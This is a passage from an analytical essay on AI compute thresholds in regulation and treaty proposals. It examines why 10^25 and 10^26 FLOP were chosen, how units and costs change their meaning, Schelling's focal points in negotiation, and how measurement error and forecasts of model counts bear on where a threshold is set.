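These statements are mostly about whether compute is the right thing to measure and how long a threshold will remain suitable. No drafter seems to have said publicly that a power of ten was chosen to signal doubt about the exact figure. Uncertainty is also no reason to choose a power of ten over another round number. A drafter who believed that risk began between 10^25 and 10^26 could equally well have written 3 × 10^25, which is close to the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

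### Thresholds just above or below existing models

Wiener gave the clearest explanation by a drafter in a 2024 letter to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He defended 10^26 as "a clear way to exclude from safety testing requirements many models" known to lack the ability to cause critical harm. He said the bill would not cover the existing public models, which developers had tested for highly hazardous capabilities. Heim and Koessler interpret the executive order similarly, as "designed to capture future models".

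The available estimates fit this account. *Data-Centric AI Governance* lists 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5, which came out after the executive order. A threshold of 10^26 is about 4.5 times the GPT-4 figure, or roughly 13 months of growth if compute quadruples each year. The gap lasted somewhat longer, since ABC News reported in September 2024, a year and a half after GPT-4's release, that no publicly available model had reached 10^26.

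This reasoning still allows a wide range of thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggests a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people then expected for GPT-5. If the next generation needed ten times as much compute, any threshold from 2.2 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26 would have worked. A range that wide always contains a power of ten, in this case 10^26, but 5 × 10^25 would also have excluded every model that existed when Biden signed the order. The wish to exclude existing models explains why the drafters looked in that range, but their choice of 10^26 within it needs another explanation, such as habit.

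The EU wanted to include the largest models of the time, and its law defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. In October 2023, Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* suggested a similar threshold for a different rule, under which cloud companies would check the identity of customers who use a lot of compute. The
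 threshold would start at the level of then-current models such as GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. *Data-Centric AI Governance* gives 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP for Claude 2, and the midpoint between the two models on a logarithmic scale is 9.3 × 10^24. A drafter who wanted a round number for "about as much as today's leading models" could easily have arrived at 10^25.

It is unclear whether the EU's negotiators reasoned this way. The European Commission explains in its guidelines why compute is relevant to a model's capabilities, but does not derive the 10^25 figure. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker thought the figure was too high. The day after the negotiators reached their agreement, he wrote that, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models were above it (Hacker, 2023). A threshold of 5 × 10^24 would have given more room for error while still leaving out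 Claude 2.

The executive order's 10^23 threshold for biological models is harder to explain as a margin above existing models. According to Heim and Koessler, specialised biological tools generally take about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, but the order set the biological threshold a thousand times lower than the general one. By July 2024, analysts had estimated that one model was above it.

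### Copying between laws and proposals

Copying probably explains much of the spread of 10^26. ABC News described SB 1047 as relying on the executive order's threshold, and the later American laws and the Korean decree use the same number. Copying spares drafters from defending a new figure, and a developer that already tracks one threshold has little extra work if another government adopts it. Heim and Koessler even recommended that the EU say "operations" instead of "floating-point operations", partly to match the American wording and make cooperation easier.

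This explanation only partly accounts for the EU's threshold. President Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023. Shortly afterwards, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*, the two members of the European Parliament leading work on the AI Act drafted four criteria with firm thresholds for a meeting on 9 November. IAPP didn't give the figures or the reasons for them. By 9 December the negotiators had agreed on 10^25, a tenth of the American number. They may have borrowed the idea of setting a compute threshold at a power of ten, but they chose a different power.

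Some later proposals refer openly to the existing laws. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the "pause button" proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, lists building on the EU's Act and the former American order as an advantage of compute thresholds. It also notes that regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for computing clusters. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes registering training runs above 10^25 FLOP and calls the order's 10^26 requirement "a slightly weaker version" of the same idea. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26, which would match the American one.

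The number is sometimes reported with the wrong unit. ABC News described 10^26 as a speed, in operations per second, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* makes the same mistake in its list of compute thresholds. A cluster that fast would run at a million times the executive order's threshold for cluster speed.

Copying can't explain where the first 10^26 came from. The order includes no calculation, and none of its drafters seems to have published one. Without one, the best explanation is probably that they wanted a threshold above existing models and wrote it in the form experts already used. The section "Round numbers as focal points in negotiation" covers how a shared round number helps governments that are still negotiating.

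### Round in one unit only

A threshold is a power of ten only in the unit its drafters chose. Researchers have often measured training compute in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the number of operations a machine running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so 10^25 FLOP is about 115,741 of them. In sources that count each multiply-add pair as one operation, 10^25 FLOP becomes 5 × 10^24 operations. The table shows what the threshold would have been if drafters had started from 10^25 FLOP but rounded to the nearest power of ten in a different unit. Its chip-hour figures use the Commission's assumption that an H100 runs at half its peak speed.

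| Unit | 10^25 FLOP in this unit | Nearest power of ten | Resulting threshold in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| PetaFLOP/s-days | 115,741 | 100,000 | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| Multiply-adds, counted once | 5 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| H100-hours | 5.6 million | 10 million | 1.8 × 10^25 |

The highest of these thresholds is 2.3 times the lowest, although all four are equally round. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.2 × 10^25, would exceed all four, but a model that took 1.5 × 10^25 would exceed only two. Changing the unit doesn't change the model, so the roundness of 10^25 can't be evidence that capabilities or risks change sharply at that point.

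Cost is another possible unit, and California used it alongside compute. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated the cost of reaching each threshold. He assumed that a developer rents H100s at $2 an hour and runs them in an 8-bit format at 40% of their peak speed. Each chip then performs 2.88 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so 10^26 FLOP takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs $69 million. Clark multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for software bugs, cluster problems and other failures, which gave $104 million.

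That is very close to the $100 million in SB 1047, but the match depends heavily on Clark's assumptions. In a 16-bit format, the H100s would run at half the speed and the cost would be about $208 million. Clark also calculated the cost for the older A100 chip, which was $119 million without the allowance for failures and $178 million with it. The drafters' public statements don't seem to show whether they derived one threshold from the other.

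Even if 10^26 FLOP had cost exactly $100 million at first, the price would not have stayed there. The amount of compute a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, according to research cited by Heim and Koessler. If Clark's estimate was right for 2024 and that trend holds, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $54 million in 2026 and $28 million in 2028. A budget of $100 million would buy nearly 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and about 10^27 by 2031.

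SB 1047 applied only to models above both thresholds, so as prices fell, the cost test would soon have decided most cases. A developer in 2026 could have trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for about $81 million and stayed outside the law. If the law had applied to models above either threshold, falling prices would have left the compute test to decide most cases.

Lowering a threshold by one power of ten can bring many more companies under it, judging by the cost of training. By the same method, Clark estimated that reaching the EU's 10^25 would cost $10.4 million. He wrote that very few American companies had probably spent $100 million on a single training run at that time, but that many companies had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that these included the French developer Mistral, and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had expected.

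### Thirds of a power of ten

Drafters use numbers that aren't powers of ten when they have a reason to, as in the Commission's one-third rule and SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning. They needed a lower threshold for modified models than for new ones, and a tenth of the new-model threshold may have seemed too low. Someone used to a logarithmic scale would see 3 × 10^25 as the obvious choice between 10^25 and 10^26, since it is roughly the midpoint on that scale.

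A third is also a simple fraction, so the choice doesn't prove that the drafters were thinking logarithmically. The European Commission justifies the ratio only by saying that it expects a modification this large to change the model significantly. It offers no data showing that a third is better than a quarter or a half.

The AI Office's consultation draft also applied the one-third rule to developers that modify their own models, and it gave a third of 10^25 FLOP as "roughly" 3 × 10^24. A third is about 3.33 × 10^24, so a modification that took 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP would have been above the rounded figure but below an actual third. The Commission dropped the rounded figures from the final guidelines and wrote only "a third".

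California's drafters do not seem to have used a consistent ratio. The compute threshold for fine-tuning was 30% of the main compute threshold, but the cost threshold for fine-tuning, $10 million, was only 10% of the main cost threshold. At Clark's prices, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $31 million in 2024, so any developer above the compute threshold would also have been far above the cost threshold. Prices would have had to fall for about three and a half years before that much compute cost $10 million. The drafters probably scaled each number down separately to the next convenient figure in its own unit, instead of converting one into the other.

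## Round numbers as focal points in negotiation

A drafter working alone may write 10^25 out of habit. Governments negotiating a threshold may also choose a power of ten because they need a figure that each will accept and expect the others to accept. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980, first published 1960) argued that people in this position often settle on a focal point, an option that each expects the others to notice.

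### How a conspicuous option ends a negotiation

Schelling began with people who want the same thing, like a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed on a meeting place. Each will go where they expect the other to go, whatever their own preference. They will probably meet if the store has one obvious place, such as a lost-and-found counter. If it has several, each has to guess which one the other has in mind.

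A focal point has to be unique as well as prominent. Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked them to choose a meeting place without talking. The eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

Bargainers also need to agree on one outcome, though they disagree about which is best. Both sides usually prefer any of a range of outcomes to no agreement. At any point in that range, at least one side would concede more if pressed, and the other side often knows it. Whether a side can gain by insisting on more depends on what the other side expects, which depends in turn on what it thinks the first side expects. Schelling thought these expectations converge on an outcome that stands out from those near it. The case for that outcome may be weak, but a negotiator can at least defend it by asking where else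 the two sides would settle.

A conspicuous limit is also easier to hold. In one of Schelling's examples, a negotiator who has demanded 60% can retreat to 50% and hold firm there, because an equal split is a recognisable place to stop. If the negotiator gives up just one more percentage point, the other side will assume that more concessions are coming, because 49% is not an obvious stopping place.

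### A threshold between two states

Suppose two states are negotiating a limit on training compute. State A wants 6 × 10^24 FLOP and State B wants 2 × 10^25, but both would accept anything in between rather than have no treaty. The only power of ten in that range is 10^25. A would have to raise its figure by two-thirds to reach it, and B would have to halve its own.

Splitting the difference is another familiar way to settle, but the states would first have to agree on how. The ordinary average is 1.3 × 10^25, while the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1.1 × 10^25. Both are slightly better for B than 10^25. B may still prefer the round number to an argument about averages, especially if it fears that A will answer a demand for 1.3 × 10^25 by offering 1.2 × 10^25.

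The example works because exactly one power of ten lies between the two positions. If A wanted 2 × 10^25 and B wanted 6 × 10^25, there would be none between them, and they would have to look for a less conspicuous number, such as 3 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25. If A wanted 6 × 10^24 and B wanted 2 × 10^26, there would be two. A would prefer 10^25 and B would prefer 10^26, and roundness would give neither state a reason to concede.

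The choice of unit also affects which thresholds are round numbers. In petaFLOP/s-days, A's original position is about 69,000 and B's is about 231,000. The power of ten between them is 100,000, or 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is better for A than 10^25 FLOP. If the negotiators count each multiply-add pair as one operation, B's opening demand becomes exactly 10^25, and B can present it as the obvious place to stop.

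Schelling thought that much of the skill in bargaining lies in preparing the ground in this way. A committee dividing costs between countries may reach a different answer depending on whether its staff prepare figures for national income or for the balance of payments. He added that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can obscure it by offering several definitions of every term. A negotiator could easily do this with training compute, because people already dispute what counts towards it. For the same reason, A and B could both sign a limit of 10^25 and later find that they disagree about which operations it covers.

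The two states, unlike the couple in the store, can talk, but Schelling's argument about deadlines suggests that they may still need a clue to coordinate. If talks end at midnight and only the final offers count, each side has a last moment to change its offer, and must decide then without knowing what the other is doing. The talks therefore end in a game without communication, as both sides know from the start. If both can foresee that they would settle on 10^25 at that last moment, neither has a reason to accept anything worse beforehand. This argument depends on a strict deadline, which diplomats can often extend.

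### Experiments on matching and bargaining

Schelling tried his puzzles on what he called an "unscientific sample". In one, he told people that they could have any sum of money they liked if they all named the same one. Of 41 people, 38 named a power of ten. The exceptions included $64 and $64,000, apparently taken from the top prizes on American quiz shows. But only 12 of the 38 people who named a power of ten chose the same one, $1,000,000.

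Other clues can outweigh roundness. When Schelling asked people to try to circle the same number as each other in the list 7, 100, 13, 26, 99, 555, slightly more of them chose 7, the first in the list, than 100, the only power of ten.

Extra information can weaken a focal point. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to cover a $25 tax between them without discussing it. Twelve of the 16 respondents proposed shares of $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people proposed an equal split instead.

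*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reports that researchers, starting with Mehta, Starmer and Sugden in *The Nature of Salience* (1994), have widely replicated Schelling's results for games in which players only need to match. It distinguishes these results from evidence about equal splits, which people may choose because they seem fair. To isolate the effect of prominence, an experimenter has to make an option stand out without making it more valuable. The roundness of 10^25 makes it stand out in this way, since a limit of 1.1 × 10^25 would have almost the same effects.

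Even a small difference in interests can make such a focal point much less effective. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked people to imagine meeting a stranger at one of two Chicago skyscrapers. When both players would earn the same amount at either building, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, so two players picked at random would meet about 82% of the time. In another version, each player would earn $101 at one building and $100 at the other, but the better-paying building was different for each player. Only 60% of 99 people then chose the Sears Tower, and the chance of meeting fell to about 52%, close to the 50% expected if both chose at random.

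The same researchers also varied the size of the difference. They labelled two options X and Y and confirmed that people preferred X when they only needed to match. They then made X better for one player and Y better for the other.

| Payoffs if both players choose the same option | Share choosing X | Expected rate of matching |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
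| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

A difference of ten cents pushed the rate of matching below the 50% that random choices would produce. In that version, the players who would gain from X chose it less often than those who would lose from it, so many pairs failed to match because each player chose the option that favored the other. With larger differences, most players on each side chose the option that paid them more. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that higher stakes made people concentrate harder on matching when the payoffs were equal, but had no effect when the payoffs differed.

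States A and B have far more at stake than one dollar in a hundred, so if these results carried over directly, the roundness of 10^25 would hardly help them agree. But the players had only one attempt and couldn't communicate, so the experiments are a poor model of treaty talks. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Cooper and colleagues in which one outcome gave the first player 600 points and the second player 200, and another reversed these amounts. Without communication, the pairs reached the first player's preferred outcome in 19% of cases. When the first player could send a nonbinding message, they reached it in 96%.

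Schelling found something similar when he let one player propose a letter before communication was cut off. Eight of the nine people who received the proposal accepted it, although they knew that this letter would pay them only $2 and another would have paid $5. He attributed this to the lack of a rival proposal. In treaty talks, the first figure proposed may attract agreement whether or not it is round, and a figure in an existing law could do the same.

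In one experiment, some people chose a round number when two other focal points competed. In the 1992 study, which Isoni and colleagues summarise, two players received playing cards and had £10 to divide if they pooled four aces. Each player wrote down a demand and received it only if the two demands totalled no more than £10. A player with three aces could argue for an equal split of £5 or a proportional share of £7.50. About half (52%) asked for £5 and 12% asked for £7.50, but 24% asked for £6, the closest round number between the two.

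The £6 compromise was a poor choice. Of the players with one ace, 48% demanded £5, which is incompatible with a demand for £6, and 33% demanded £2.50. Asking for £6 would therefore have succeeded between 33% and 52% of the time, while asking for £5 would have succeeded at least 81% of the time. Some players evidently found £6 attractive, but too few of their partners expected it.

### Round figures and limits of degree

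Schelling also pointed to round figures in diplomacy. When governments discussed how to fund UNRRA, the relief agency the Allies set up during the Second World War, they considered many formulas and agreed on 1% of each country's gross national product. He acknowledged that the United States also preferred this formula. Within a few years of the war, several Middle Eastern countries and oil companies had agreed to share oil revenue equally. A precedent may have influenced the later agreements as much as the simplicity of an equal split did.

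Schelling thought the theory would be trivial if it only meant that negotiators round off the last few dollars of a price. A car dealer who quotes $2,507.63 is practically asking the customer to take off the $7.63, but both already know roughly what the car will cost. He made the stronger claim that prominence can shift the whole outcome and give one side more bargaining power. For compute thresholds, rounding 1.1 × 10^25 down to 10^25 would be a trivial effect, but the stronger claim would apply if prominence led negotiators to choose 10^25 over 10^26.

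Schelling also doubted that unwritten limits could rest on differences of degree. In the Second World War, the two sides refrained from using poison gas, largely without a formal agreement. A more complicated understanding, such as gas only against soldiers or only in defence, would have left each side guessing which exceptions the other had in mind, whereas "no gas" needed no explanation. He made the same argument about nuclear weapons. They come in a continuous range of sizes and a state could draw a line at any of them, so no particular size would hold as well as a complete ban.

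A compute threshold is this kind of limit, a point on a continuous range of sizes. Schelling's reasoning implies that two rival states without a treaty would find it easier to refrain from large training runs altogether than to stay below 10^25 FLOP. He allowed that a line on a map can work when nothing better is available, and gave the 38th parallel in Korea as an example. That parallel had already divided the two Korean states before the war, so it was conspicuous because of its history as well as its geometry.

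His doubts apply less to limits that negotiators put in writing. The nuclear test limit of 150 kilotons was not a power of ten, and statistical studies concluded that the Soviet Union observed it. Once a treaty states a number, both sides know the limit, even if the number is unremarkable. Prominence should matter more while they are choosing the number, or if one of them later asks to change it.

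### The reasoning behind the treaty proposals

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the lowest thresholds of the proposals that give figures for training compute. It would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it from 10^22. MIRI is a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it safely. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of thresholds.

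MIRI argues for caution mainly because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or even an AI that could do AI research by itself. Researchers can predict how a model's error in guessing the next token will fall as training compute grows, but they cannot reliably predict dangerous abilities from that error. The predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, while both are improving quickly. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard. It therefore wants the limit set well below the compute used to train the leading models, although it did not yet consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense.

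The two thresholds rest on different assumptions about progress. MIRI assumes that 10^24 FLOP, the prohibition threshold, would not be enough for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the treaty takes effect. Above the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, inspectors could check that a developer was using only algorithms from before the agreement. They would not see smaller training runs, which could use algorithms discovered in secret, so MIRI is betting that even those discoveries would not make superintelligence possible with less than 10^22 FLOP.

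MIRI also had reasons not to set the figures too low. It wants to leave people with the most useful AI that is still safe, and it set the monitoring threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. It also connects the figures to its limit on unmonitored hardware, 16 H100 chips, which it says would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. That time corresponds to the chips' full 16-bit speed, and at the 50% utilisation the European Commission assumes, they would need about four years.

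These reasons support a general level much better than an exact number. MIRI says 10^24 FLOP is a little below the training compute of some near-frontier models, and gives about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A limit of 2 × 10^24 would also have been below both, and 5 × 10^23 would have been more cautious. MIRI calls its thresholds a best guess and says it isn't committed to them.

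Better algorithms could also close the gap between the limit and those two models. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and imagines the treaty taking effect after one or two years. By then, 10^24 FLOP could train a model as capable as one that took between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI chose the figure, and both models fall within that range.

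If progress continued at that rate, the treaty's members would have to lower the limit by a factor of ten about every two years to keep capabilities constant. The draft restricts research partly to prevent this, and also lets members change the thresholds. But a limit that everyone expects to move is a weaker focal point, because Schelling valued focal points as places where neither side expects further retreat.

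The other proposals set much higher limits for prohibited training: 10^25 FLOP for Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 for both Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre. Three of the four proposals also set a lower level for licensing or monitoring, which is always exactly a hundredth of the prohibited level. The speed limits for computing installations listed by Koopmanschap and Barten have the same gap. Miotti and colleagues would ban installations above 10^19 FLOP per second and Aguirre would ban those above 10^20, in each case a hundred times the speed at which an installation would need a licence. An installation running at the speed limit would reach the training limit in about 116 days under Aguirre's plan and in more than three years under Miotti and colleagues' plan.

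The levels within each plan thus differ by whole powers of ten, and so do the plans. Rounding to the nearest power of ten changes a figure by at most a factor of about 3.2, but the highest prohibition threshold is a thousand times the lowest. Even if every team had rounded an exact calculation, rounding could explain only a small part of the difference between the plans.

Roundness would not help much if supporters of 10^24 and 10^27 had to negotiate, because they would have four powers of ten to choose from, including their own positions. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 3.2 × 10^25, falls between 10^25 and 10^26. Precedent would not settle the matter either, because the stricter side could cite the EU's 10^25 and the other side the 10^26 in American state laws.

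The negotiators would still have to weigh the danger of larger models against the difficulty of finding violations. Under the Commission's assumptions, 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days, but reaching 10^27 in 100 days would take more than 230,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four below that level. 1,000 H100s would need about one megawatt and could use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. MIRI accepts that larger training runs are easier to notice but gives this little weight in setting its thresholds.

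The scale at which a facility needs large cooling towers is closer to Schelling's natural boundaries, since inspectors can see the towers from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten say such towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A treaty could use that scale as a limit on unmonitored sites, but deriving a training threshold from it would also require an assumption about how long a site could run. The limit would also be too high for MIRI's purpose, because a site of 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three days.

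### Telling a focal point from a habit

Each of the four treaty proposals came from a single team, which didn't have to reach agreement with an opponent. The teams may have chosen figures they thought governments would easily accept, but MIRI discusses its reasons at length without mentioning this. Officials in one institution also set the EU's 10^23 threshold. Habit is the simpler explanation for all of these figures. The EU's 10^25 threshold is a better candidate for a focal point because it came out of negotiations, though nobody seems to have published the opening positions.

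The positions each side took before they settled on 10^25 would be useful evidence of whether the round number helped them to agree. If one side had asked for 6 × 10^24 and the other for 2 × 10^25, it probably did. If both had proposed powers of ten from the start, habit would be enough to explain the result. Minutes of the talks could show whether anyone rejected a figure such as 2 × 10^25 on the grounds that the other side would then ask for 3 × 10^25.

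An experiment could separate the two explanations more cleanly. Researchers could ask one group of policy specialists to name the threshold they think best, and offer a second group a reward for naming the same threshold as a partner. If powers of ten were equally common in both groups, habit would explain them. If they were much more common in the second group, people would be using them to coordinate. Schelling's money puzzle can't answer this, because everyone in his sample was trying to match. Giving a third group conflicting payoffs and letting its members talk would test whether the failures that Crawford and colleagues found also occur in conditions closer to a negotiation.

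Future revisions offer another test of whether negotiators choose powers of ten out of habit or because they are focal points. Both explanations predict that negotiators would move from 10^25 to 10^26 more often than to a figure in between. But if the cause is habit, a good technical case for 2 × 10^25 should easily persuade them, just as the Commission readily chose a third when it needed a ratio for modified models. If the number is a focal point, a state might accept the technical case and still refuse the change, for fear that the next request would be harder to resist.

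## How precisely a threshold can be defended

Outside estimates of training compute are often wrong by a factor of two or three, so lawmakers may seem to gain nothing by placing a threshold more finely than the nearest power of ten. On this view, a law that distinguishes 10^25 FLOP from 2 × 10^25 is falsely precise if nobody can reliably tell them apart. Heim and Koessler take a similar view of measurement, writing that the exact counting method isn't critical because the compute used for pre-training grows about fourfold a year.

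The argument holds for a single model close to the threshold, where an estimate can be little better than chance at showing which side the model is on (see "Deciding whether a model has crossed the line"). But lawmakers choose a threshold for many models at once, and most of the errors offset each other across the group.

### Moving a threshold among sixty models

Suppose developers have trained 60 models whose true compute is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Each order of magnitude then contains 20 models, so 40 of the 60 are above 10^25. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 moves it by log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.477 orders of magnitude, which exempts about 9.5 models (20 × 0.477).

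Now suppose the regulator has only estimates with factor-of-three uncertainty, for which the standard deviation is 0.29 orders of magnitude. An estimate puts a model on the wrong side when the threshold lies between the true count and the estimate. The expected number of misplaced models is therefore the number of models per order of magnitude times the average size of an error. For a bell curve, the average error is 0.80 standard deviations, so:

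misplaced models = 20 × 0.80 × 0.29 ≈ 4.6

The result is the same at 3 × 10^25. The misplaced models are split about evenly between small ones that look too large and large ones that look too small, so the regulator will find about 40 models above the lower threshold and about 30.5 above the higher one, which are also the true numbers. Raising the threshold still releases about 9.5 models on average, although not always the right ones. For example, the regulator has a 79% chance of placing a model that took 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP above the lower threshold and a 20% chance of placing it above the higher one.

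The table repeats the calculation for other levels of uncertainty. Its last column gives the smallest change in the threshold that reclassifies more models than measurement error misclassifies.

| Uncertainty (90% interval) | Misplaced models out of 60 | Smallest change that affects more models |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.3 | 1.1 | Factor of 1.14 |
| Factor of 2 | 2.9 | Factor of 1.4 |
| Factor of 3 | 4.6 | Factor of 1.7 |
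| Factor of 10 | About 9.5 | Factor of 3.1 |

Moving a threshold affects more models than measurement error does if the threshold moves by a factor larger than roughly the square root of the uncertainty. This doesn't depend on there being 60 models, because a larger number would raise both counts by the same factor. A regulator with factor-of-three uncertainty could therefore sensibly choose between 10^25, 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. If the regulator used developers' own records, which are accurate to within 30%, even a move from 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^25 would affect more models than the errors do. Measurement error comes close to justifying a restriction to powers of ten only when the uncertainty is a factor of ten.

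In practice, larger models are rarer. If they become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in compute, factor-of-three uncertainty in compute estimates makes the number of models that appear to be above any threshold about 25% too high. This percentage is the same at 10^25 and 3 × 10^25, so raising the threshold from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 still exempts two-thirds of the models that appeared to be above the lower one.

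The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If analysts overestimate every model's compute by a factor of 1.4, that has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that factor. Changing the counting rules can have a similar effect. The rules in "How the choice of what to count changes the total" gave totals for one model that differed by more than a factor of three. The meaning of a threshold of 2 × 10^25 therefore depends on the list of operations that goes with it.

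### Why the reasons are coarser than the measurements

Lawmakers who want to write 2 × 10^25 also need a reason to prefer it to 10^25, and such reasons are hard to find. They might want to cover the most advanced models, but Erben and colleagues put the growth in training compute at four- to fivefold a year. At fivefold growth, the largest training runs would go from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 in about eight months. The EU's negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, and the duties began 20 months later. If compute grew at the usual rate, the largest training runs became ten to fifteen times larger in the meantime.

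Another aim might be to cover every model above a certain level of capability. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed to reach that level, but nobody knows exactly how fast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives estimates ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. In two years' time, 10^25 FLOP would achieve what takes 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP today on the lowest estimate, and 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP on the highest. A drafter setting a threshold to match today's dangerous capabilities in two years' time would therefore have to choose from a range whose highest figure is almost nine times its lowest.

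Developers can also improve a model after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can have as much effect as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They want regulators to judge a threshold by the capabilities of finished products such as ChatGPT, so regulators would have to account for improvements that may not exist yet.

Using more compute for inference, which means running the model after training, can also compensate for less training. A developer can let the model reason at length, or generate many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training FLOP without these techniques may require only 10^24 with them. This difference of two orders of magnitude is an illustration of what is possible, not a measurement. No existing threshold covers it, because according to the same paper every current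 regime attaches its duties to training compute and none to inference.

Experts disagree about whether to raise or lower a threshold. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they make models trained with a given amount of compute more dangerous. But they also let start-ups and universities train models that once only large companies could afford, so a lower threshold would burden many more organisations. Heim and Koessler add that there would be reason to raise the threshold if regulators learned that models just above it are harmless, or if society got better at coping with such models, for example by using AI to defend against cyberattacks.

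Current knowledge about risk is too imprecise to justify choosing 10^25 over 2 × 10^25, or the reverse. If the evidence shows only that serious risk begins somewhere between 10^25 and 10^26, it supports every figure in that range equally, and lawmakers can choose among them on other grounds, such as how many models a regulator can examine.

### How many models lie near the thresholds

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, that was officially reported to exceed 10^25 FLOP, plus a few that analysts estimated to exceed it. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. According to two forecasts from that spring, the number of models above these levels would grow quickly.

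*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26. Its 90% intervals are 103 to 306 models for the lower threshold and 45 to 148 for the higher one. It also forecasts that each year will add more models than the year before.

Epoch AI first projected the size of the largest training run from trends in spending, chip prices and training time. It then assumed that the sizes of other models would be distributed below the largest much as they had been since 2010. It counted only notable models, such as those that many researchers cited or that set a record on a test. It counted each new training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 counted as one model.

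| Epoch AI's projections of notable models above 10^26 FLOP | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | – | 10 | – |
| Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Start of 2028 | – | 80 | – |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Interpolating between Epoch AI's median forecasts gives around 140 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, while Kumar and Manning forecast 81.

The two sets of totals allow only a rough estimate of how many models lie just above each threshold, because neither separately counts the models within a factor of three of it. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, 84 models lie between 10^25 and 10^26. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 40 lie between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25, and raising the EU's threshold to 3 × 10^25 would exclude them. If models are equally dense just below 10^25, factor-of-three uncertainty would put about 19 on the wrong side of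 the current threshold. For the American threshold, Epoch AI's median projection has 235 models above 10^26 in 2030 and more than 100 above 10^27. That leaves at most about 135 between the two, and roughly 60 of those would be within a factor of three of 10^26. The exact position of a threshold therefore determines whether dozens of models are covered, even though the reasons for that position are vague.

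However, the forecasts are a poor guide to where the threshold should be set. Kumar and Manning's forecast of the number of models above the threshold only halves when the threshold rises tenfold. If their forecast is twice too high, a regulator that used it to limit its workload could set the threshold about ten times too high. Workload can justify a more precise figure for the next few months, when the regulator can count models that exist or are in training, but not for a law that has to last until 2030.

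### The case for moving the EU threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, though their study doesn't bind the Commission. They argue that 10^25 would cover too many models, including earlier generations that probably don't pose systemic risks, while 10^26 would leave regulators a manageable number to evaluate. They think a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

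The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models, without naming a date. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time, since lawmakers who meant the models of 2024 would have said so. On that reading, a threshold fixed at 10^25 FLOP covers more and more models that the law was not written for.

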